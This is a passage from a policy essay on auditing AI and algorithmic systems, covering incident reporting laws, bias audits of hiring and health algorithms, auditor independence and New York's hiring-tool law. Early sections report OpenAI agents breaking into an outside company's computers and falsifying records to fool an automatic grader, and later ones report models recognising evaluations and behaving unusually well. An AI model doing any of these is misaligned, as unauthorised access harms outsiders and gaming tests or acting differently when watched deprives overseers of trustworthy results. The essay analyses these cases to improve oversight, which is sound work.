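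The lawyers have a serious argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This seems to describe the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a release, but not "testing in real world conditions". It defines that phrase in terms of planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental break-in well, even one into a real company's computers.

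A broad reading of the exemption would prevent the Commission from examining the stage at which OpenAI's agents did the damage, but a narrow reading could burden laboratories that test models in genuine isolation. It would make sense to end the exemption when a test affects outsiders, but the current text does not clearly draw that line, so the courts may have to.

### Reporting deadlines and California's lawsuit

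California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours. It covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

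Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI connected the suspicious activity to the attack on 20 July, and the incident became public the next day. The longer delay came earlier, while nobody at the company knew about the attack, and a reporting deadline cannot shorten that period.

It is also unclear whether California's definition covers the incident. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify records, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, but METR found that they were trying to fool an automatic grader and saw no attempts to fool people. A better definition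 would include any unauthorised access to an outsider's computers, whether or not anybody was hurt, much as driverless-car companies have to report certain crashes.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has ruled on the allegation. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, including about the safeguards that METR's terms excluded. But lawsuits are slow, and a settlement could keep much of the evidence from the public.

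### Federal proposals to put evaluators inside companies

The United States has no federal law that requires an investigation of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had made by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

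| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

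Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. Any bill the current Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes strong legislation more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it, as Transformer noted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026).

The July incidents are a good argument for placing evaluators inside companies. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a regulator that examined only models awaiting release would not have seen it. An evaluator already on site could also have ordered the company to preserve its logs on the first day, without first negotiating which dates and questions to cover.

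One objection is that evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their view of what is normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits this risk by moving them to new sites after some years. Each evaluator would also be one more person who could leak a model or trade secrets. The government would have to compete with the companies' salaries to hire anyone good enough. AISI's exercise also shows that government evaluators can cause incidents themselves.

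The most important objection is that officials on the premises might not know what is happening. OpenAI's own employees were there, and for eight days they did not notice that about 700 agents had attacked another company. A few officials on site would probably have missed it too. To be useful, they would need live access to the logs, software to search them, the power to halt a test, and a duty to report to someone outside the company.

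## Judging whether an audit's result can be relied on

The legislators, judges and buyers who read an audit report can rarely check the evidence behind it, even when the auditors had live access to the company's logs. But these readers can learn a lot from how the auditors worked. They should start with the objective the system was tested against, because a careful audit against the wrong objective can pass a harmful system.

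### Whether the audit examined the right objective

US health systems use software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. It wanted to find people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

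The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, black patients had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so an auditor who checked the algorithm against its own target would have found little wrong. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because black patients had less access to care, and this lower spending led to lower scores.

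To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this rise to a better target, but no retrained model achieved it. In the new models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained, black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled their share, a large improvement but much smaller than the simulated one.

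Using cost as the target made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The patients in the chronic-conditions model's top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those in the cost model's top group. A hospital could defend either choice, but should have to do so openly. A good audit report states what the score is for, which measurable quantity stands in for that aim, and whether the two are related in the same way for every group. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also want it to identify who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. Some audit offices may not question a government's policy goals, but they can still check whether the chosen quantity serves the stated goal.

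### Whether averages hide differences

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended the ones whose results resembled those of the employer's existing staff.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The vendor's researchers had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and found no problem. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.80 and a gap too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received about 26% of applications from black applicants.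 For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received about 15% of applications from Asian applicants.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the mechanism using a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 black and 1,000 white people apply for each kind of job. The model recommends 700 black and 500 white applicants for the warehouse, and 300 black and 500 white applicants for finance. Overall it recommends 1,000 people from each group, a perfect ratio of 1, but the ratio for black applicants in finance is 0.6. The real pattern was more one-sided, since only 0.5% of positions disadvantaged white applicants.

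Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, as does repeating a monitoring check every week. Before Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, 17.6% of positions failed for black applicants. A reader should therefore check that an audit breaks down its results by position and corrects for the number of tests.

The tool had passed its vendor's analysis, not a legally required audit. But the official example for New York City's hiring-tool law appears to combine data from several employers, so an audit under that law could miss the same disparities. About 60% of applicants in the study did not state their race, and the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well, so they did not show that anyone broke the law. Stanford (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased.

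Even a ratio for every position can miss harm to individuals. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that people would need to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that did not share one screening vendor, and applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as chance predicts. An employer cannot detect this kind of repeated rejection by auditing its own hiring, so a regulator would need the vendor's records.

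### Whether the system behaved as it does in ordinary use

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes an outside audit of pymetrics in 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues read the company's source code and tried, without success, to get a biased model past its checks. They concluded that pymetrics correctly applied the four-fifths rule to its models before release. But that check used a group of past players that pymetrics had assembled with equal numbers from each demographic category, and the audit did not cover the results of real applicants. The 2020 audit and the Stanford study can therefore both be right, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from the test group. Treating the audit as proof of fair hiring would go beyond what the auditors claimed.

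Organisations can also prepare for a test they know about, and general-purpose models increasingly show signs of recognising evaluations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research all found this in a 2025 model. The model generally behaved unusually well after noticing a test. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on another 2025 model because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

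The developers' 2026 system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results, suggest that the problem has grown. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. In September, OpenAI listed the model's awareness of evaluations as one limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. The UK institute had the same problem when it replayed its July incident, because the newer models that behaved better also suspected a test more often.

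Counts of the times a model writes that it is being tested miss the cases where it recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Such a remark also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. But if a model often recognised the test, a reader should treat a good result as the best behaviour to expect from it in ordinary use.

Auditors have several partial remedies. One is to test without warning, through an ordinary account. Wilson and colleagues kept their methods secret from pymetrics throughout the audit. Secrecy prevents people from preparing, but a model may still detect a test from its content. Unannounced tests of a live system can also waste officials' time or, if the system is an AI agent, harm strangers.

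Auditors can also compare test results with logs of real use. If a chatbot gives wrong answers to 1% of test questions but in 4% of real conversations, the test understates the error rate. The gap may exist only because the public asks harder questions, so the auditor should also give the chatbot a sample of real questions under test conditions, with personal details removed. However, logs contain only situations that have already arisen, so they may not show how an agent would act in a rare emergency.

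No model can have memorised new questions, but using them makes this year's score hard to compare with last year's unless the auditor keeps some old questions private and reuses them. New questions may also look just as much like a test as old ones.

### Who chose and paid the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator and 473 plants. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Audits often cost less than proper measurements would have, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

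The experiment changed four things for half the plants. It assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent an independent agency to recheck a sample of readings without warning, and in the second year linked pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest auditors. Because the four changes were tested together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

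The rechecks were probably important. Each reading had a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, so an auditor who falsified ten independent readings had only about an 11% chance of escaping detection (0.8¹⁰). Gujarat already barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could disqualify dishonest ones, but these rules had not kept them honest. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar limit of ten consecutive years for auditors of large platforms, as Cen and Alur note. An AI regulator could copy the rechecks by recalculating a sample of impact ratios from the original records, though rechecking a judgement about ethics would be harder.

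Pymetrics paid for its 2020 audit, and the auditors took precautions against its influence. The money went to their university as a grant and arrived before they delivered their findings. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Wilson has made the contract and budget public in *Algorithm Audits*. But the company still influenced the scope. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as black women. They also did not test whether the company's games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise. It therefore helps to read an audit's scope before its conclusion.

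An audit of HireVue, another hiring vendor, was much weaker. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the auditor examined only the company's documents about one assessment, and HireVue then misrepresented the findings in a press release. Brookings notes that the academics who audited pymetrics had other income, while HireVue's auditor was a company that depended on such work. Two cases are too few to prove that the auditors' sources of income explain the difference, but that explanation fits the evidence from Gujarat.

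### Whether another team could repeat the work

The finding that the health algorithm was biased is unusually secure because the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis and confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. A company has little reason to confirm a fault in its own product unless the evidence is strong. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

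The Stanford finding is harder to repeat. The researchers' access to the data ended on 31 December 2025, so another team would need the vendor's permission. That team could then check the scores exactly, because the models always give the same score for the same game results. A chatbot's answers vary, so a team repeating a chatbot audit should expect a similar failure rate but not identical answers.

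Many audits are less open than either of these. Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed auditors for *Who Audits the Auditors?*. According to Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, almost none could share their methods or results, though almost all thought the law should require them to. If the data must stay confidential, the report can still give the counts, the formulas, the sampling method and the exact version tested. A regulator can hold the rest so that someone outside the company can check it.

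### How long the result holds after an update

Wilson and colleagues stated that their findings applied to pymetrics' practices in summer 2020 and not to later products. Few buyers will remember this limit when a vendor shows them an old certificate. Laws differ on when assessments must be repeated or reviewed, as Cen and Alur's survey shows. New York City requires an audit of hiring tools every year. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Canada's federal rules require agencies to review their impact assessments on a schedule and when a system changes.

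Requiring a new audit every year is simple to enforce, but a vendor may replace its model the week after an audit. Requiring one after each significant change avoids that problem but lets the vendor argue that a change was minor. It makes sense to use both rules and to list in the audit report the changes that would make the result invalid, such as a new model, a different cutoff or use on a new group of people. A result can also go out of date without any update to the system if the data it receives drifts over time.

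A full audit after every update would cost too much, but a short repeat test can show whether one is necessary. Suppose a chatbot answers 180 of 200 questions correctly before an update and 170 after it. If the auditor used a different set of questions each time, 90% and 85% would be too close to show a decline. But an auditor who used the same 200 questions both times can learn more by counting the answers that changed. Say 15 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the update had made the chatbot neither better nor worse, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

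### Audits done by AI

METR's investigators used one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to read most of the records. Auditors often can't avoid using a model this way, but they should explain in their report how they measured its mistakes. A high score on a general benchmark is poor evidence that a model can spot a wrong reason in a benefits letter. Auditors should check the model against human graders, as in the chatbot tests, and report missed faults and false alerts separately for each language and kind of failure.

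The auditing model may also share the audited model's weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues note that models from different companies can make correlated decisions, especially if they share training data or an underlying model. If two chatbots have learned the same outdated tax rule, one will mark the other's wrong answer as correct.

Auditors can plant faults to measure how often two auditing models miss the same ones. Suppose they plant 300 faults and each model misses 30. If the models' mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 3 of the same faults. If both miss the same 18, the second model has caught only 12 of the 30 faults that the first one missed, and the audit report should not present the two as independent checks.

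Choosing an auditing model from another developer may reduce the overlap, and it avoids having a company's product judge itself. For questions with a definite answer, such as how much tax somebody owes, a simple program that applies the published rules is a better check than a second language model. For other questions, auditors need subject experts to grade some of the answers, including ones that every model marked as correct.

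## Enforcing audit duties and correcting what audits find

Even an indisputable audit finding has no effect until somebody acts on it. The response depends partly on how serious the problem is, but mostly on who found it, because many auditors can only recommend changes.

### What can follow a finding

| Consequence | Who can usually impose it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Audit office or inspectorate | The organisation can fix the fault and does not dispute it |
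| Follow-up report | The same body, some time later | The organisation agreed to act, and somebody needs to check |
| Order to change the system | Regulator | The system breaks a law and the organisation will not repair it |
| Suspension | Regulator, or the organisation itself | People could come to serious harm before a repair is ready |
| Fine | Regulator or court | The breach has already happened, and others may be tempted |
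| Compensation | Court, or a government by choice | Identifiable people lost something |

If an audit office cannot persuade a ministry to stop using a dangerous system, it can pass the evidence to a regulator. But poor practice that breaks no law may only ever lead to a recommendation, however much harm it does.

Urgency can justify acting before anyone fully understands the fault. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways within a week because the next mistake could have killed a road worker, and a fine would have come too late to prevent that.

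Fines also work poorly against public bodies. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the national tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of childcare benefit applicants' nationality, but the money only moved from one part of the state to another. EU law lets each country decide whether its data protection authority may fine public bodies. A fine does put an official verdict on record, though, which can help people who claim compensation.

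Compensation requires a list of the people affected. The Dutch government could repay students because the student finance agency knew whom it had checked.

### New York City's yearly bias audit

A private company has more reason to fear a fine, at least if it expects the regulator to notice the breach. One test of this is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission audits of their own hiring software and leaves the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to find the employers that don't.

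The city passed the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer has three main duties:

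- It hires an independent auditor, who calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.
- It posts a summary of the results on its website.
- It tells applicants that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless a different law, such as disability law, requires it.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies by posting that figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law relies on publicity to steer applicants away from unfair employers and employers towards vendors whose tools look fair. This can work only if the results are easy to find, but the city does not collect them in one place.

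The law also leaves auditors much freedom. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or how to interpret the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that the data may come from any place and any period, and that population figures in some published audits made them doubt whether the applicants were from New York at all. The gap they describe is real, although they work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with the law, and so have an interest in more demanding rules.

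### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions people reached from other evidence.

An employer that combines a software score with an interview and a written test needs an audit if the score counts for 40% of the decision and the other two count for 30% each. The employer doesn't need one if each counts for a third and the score never overrules the others, even though the software is the same and may keep the same applicants from being hired.

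Employers make this judgement themselves, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging it. To check it, an outsider would need to know how managers weigh the score in practice, and even the managers may not be able to say.

Employers have complained about the vagueness too. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership testimony on the impact of artificial intelligence on the workforce* calls the law premature and says it has confused both employers and city agencies. The business group has an interest in lighter regulation, but it agrees about the vagueness with the researchers who want the law to work better.

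The duties fall only on employers and employment agencies, although most lease their tools from vendors. The vendor usually holds the training data and the model, and may be in another state. An employer can therefore be responsible for an audit without having the evidence needed to commission it properly.

### How few employers posted audits

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found published results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. In the fullest search, done that autumn for *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might.

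| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The study rightly does not conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Some may have sent notices by email, or posted an audit where the students did not find it. The study's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The sample also leans towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and other parts of the job market may differ.

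The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

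Hiding a bad audit can be less expensive for an employer than publishing it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. (The law is unclear about whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts separately.) If the city caught one in 50 employers who hid an audit, even that maximum fine would average about $11,000 a year per employer. Posting a low ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Federal regulators' retreat from the four-fifths rule may make employers slightly less afraid of being sued, but private lawsuits remain possible.

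Even the audits that employers post leave out some groups. An auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the audits in the Cornell study omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders number fewer than 3,000 in New York City, so hardly any audit has to include them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would abolish the exclusion. But a ratio based on a dozen people means very little, and a better rule would require auditors to publish the counts and combine several years of data.

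### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective.

The city relied on complaints and had received two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Helpline staff sent many callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

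The helpline's mistakes probably don't explain why only two complaints arrived in two years. If real complaints went astray at the same rate as the test calls, those two would imply only about eight attempts, in a city with millions of workers. More likely, applicants did not know that software had assessed them. An employer that breaks the law by not telling them also removes the main way for anyone to discover the violation.

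The Comptroller's auditors then checked the department's reviews of 32 companies that had posted bias audits, which the department had found through publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department had identified one problem, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

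The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies, and nobody has tested them in a hearing. But the department can't easily blame the gap on a lack of access, because both sides could read the published audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook, or consulted the city's technology office on whether a company had broken the law. All 32 companies had published something, so the figures don't cover employers that posted no audit, where the worst problems are likely to be.

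One reason is that the city gave the job to an agency not equipped for it. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department lacked expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said the department took an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints. *Null Compliance* described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors found that it had this power and rarely used it.

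The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had seldom looked for any. It also cited its limited resources. Of the 13 recommendations, it accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year.

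The agency agreed to handle complaints better, but this is a small change because it had received only two in two years. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's report, though it might look at some of them.

### New York in 2026

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect tougher enforcement, because the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. The firm advises clients to list their automated hiring tools now. In a speech in the autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing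 laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

This removes the department's best excuse, but narrowing employers' discretion would still take a change to the law or the rules. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes plans for new consumer rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, tax preparers and funeral prices, but not for revising the hiring-tool rules in the same chapter of the city's code.

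New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A bill from May, described in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints and a director who could recommend enforcement. The bill was still in committee in June. A portal would have made complaining easier for the Comptroller's test callers, but it wouldn't help applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them.

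The city could achieve more with a small change, which is to require every large employer to file a yearly statement of which hiring tools it uses, how much weight each one gets, and why any of them is exempt from the law. The department could then check a random sample. An employer could still lie, but it would have to do so in writing, and an inspector could compare the statement with the employer's practice.

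### Other laws that make companies commission audits

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls Local Law 144 the most developed audit mandate of its time, but notes that laws are often vague about what "auditing" an AI means. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of the New York law's problems. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Companies cannot exempt themselves, because the European Commission decides which ones are covered based on their number of users, though they can challenge its decision in court.

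The auditor must also judge whether the platform meets its duties under the Act and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. A New York employer, by contrast, does not have to explain even a very poor impact ratio. The platform must later publish the audit report and its response, although it may remove confidential information.

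The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and it conducts its own investigations rather than leaving them to the platforms' auditors. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, partly over misleading verification badges, after a two-year investigation.

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Large developers will need an audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

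All three laws rely on skills and money that governments lack. New York's department reviewed 32 companies in two years, and it could not have calculated impact ratios for every employer in the city. Private auditors can do many audits at once, and the companies that profit from the software pay for them. A mandate also creates steady work, which should help the profession train people.

The auditor depends on the client for its fee, its data and often its next contract. This may be a worse problem in Illinois than in New York. A firm that audits hundreds of employers can lose one without much harm, but only a few companies develop frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in them could lose much of its income by upsetting a single client. But having so few companies to audit also makes the remedies from the Gujarat pollution experiment, including the rechecks, much easier to copy.

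Rechecking is the remedy that would cost New York the least to adopt. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want regulators to re-examine a small random share of audited systems in depth, by running each system with its developer and auditor present. They deserve credit for proposing this, since some of the audits that failed could be their own.

### A finding that a Swedish agency rejected

Public agencies can ignore findings too, and for longer than most companies could. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning algorithm to select which claims to check for a benefit that pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. In 2018 the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, which examines the benefits system but cannot give orders, concluded that the algorithm, as then designed, did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept the algorithm.

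In November 2024 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of data that the inspectorate had gathered on claims from 2017. The algorithm had disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. The data also included claims that the agency had picked at random, so the journalists could compare mistakes as well as selection rates. They found that the algorithm wrongly flagged these groups more often.

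The agency argued that a flag does not determine the outcome, since an investigator reviews the claim and parents who are entitled to the money receive it. That is a fair point about the final payment, but an investigation is intrusive and can delay the money, even for parents who have done nothing wrong.

Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry into a government agency's AI system in June 2025. The agency stopped using the system during the inquiry, and in November the authority closed the case because the risk had ended. Withdrawing the system stopped the harm quickly, but closing the case left the system's earlier selections without a ruling, which makes it harder for anyone to claim compensation for them.

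### What went with correction

The Swedish agency kept the algorithm for seven years after the inspectorate criticized it, but gave it up within months of an inquiry by a body that could have ordered it to stop. Waymo lost access to the freeways at once because the regulator controlled its permits. The power to order changes therefore seems to matter, even if nobody uses it. It isn't always necessary, since the Dutch probation service paused OxRec on inspectors' advice.

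Publicity may also matter, since that pause came on the day the inspectors published their report. In Sweden, too, the official inquiry followed the newspaper reports.

Good evidence alone did not ensure correction. The Dutch government apologised to students after data came from the national statistics office, but the Swedish inspectorate had data on real claims in 2018 and the agency dismissed its analysis. It may matter more whether the organisation can manage without the system. Probation staff could fall back on a questionnaire. The six Dutch algorithms that failed the national audit stayed in use, and the alternative to them was more checking by hand.

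These cases are few, and several of the conditions occurred together, so nobody can tell which of them led to corrections. The cases are also well known because journalists or parliaments took an interest in them. An agency that reads a critical report and quietly fixes its software rarely makes the news, so the known cases probably make publicity seem more necessary than it is.

In Sweden, the data protection authority opened its inquiry seven years after the inspectorate had reported. An auditor without the power to give orders can help avoid such a delay with little effort, by sending its evidence to the responsible regulator on the day it publishes and announcing when it will return to check.
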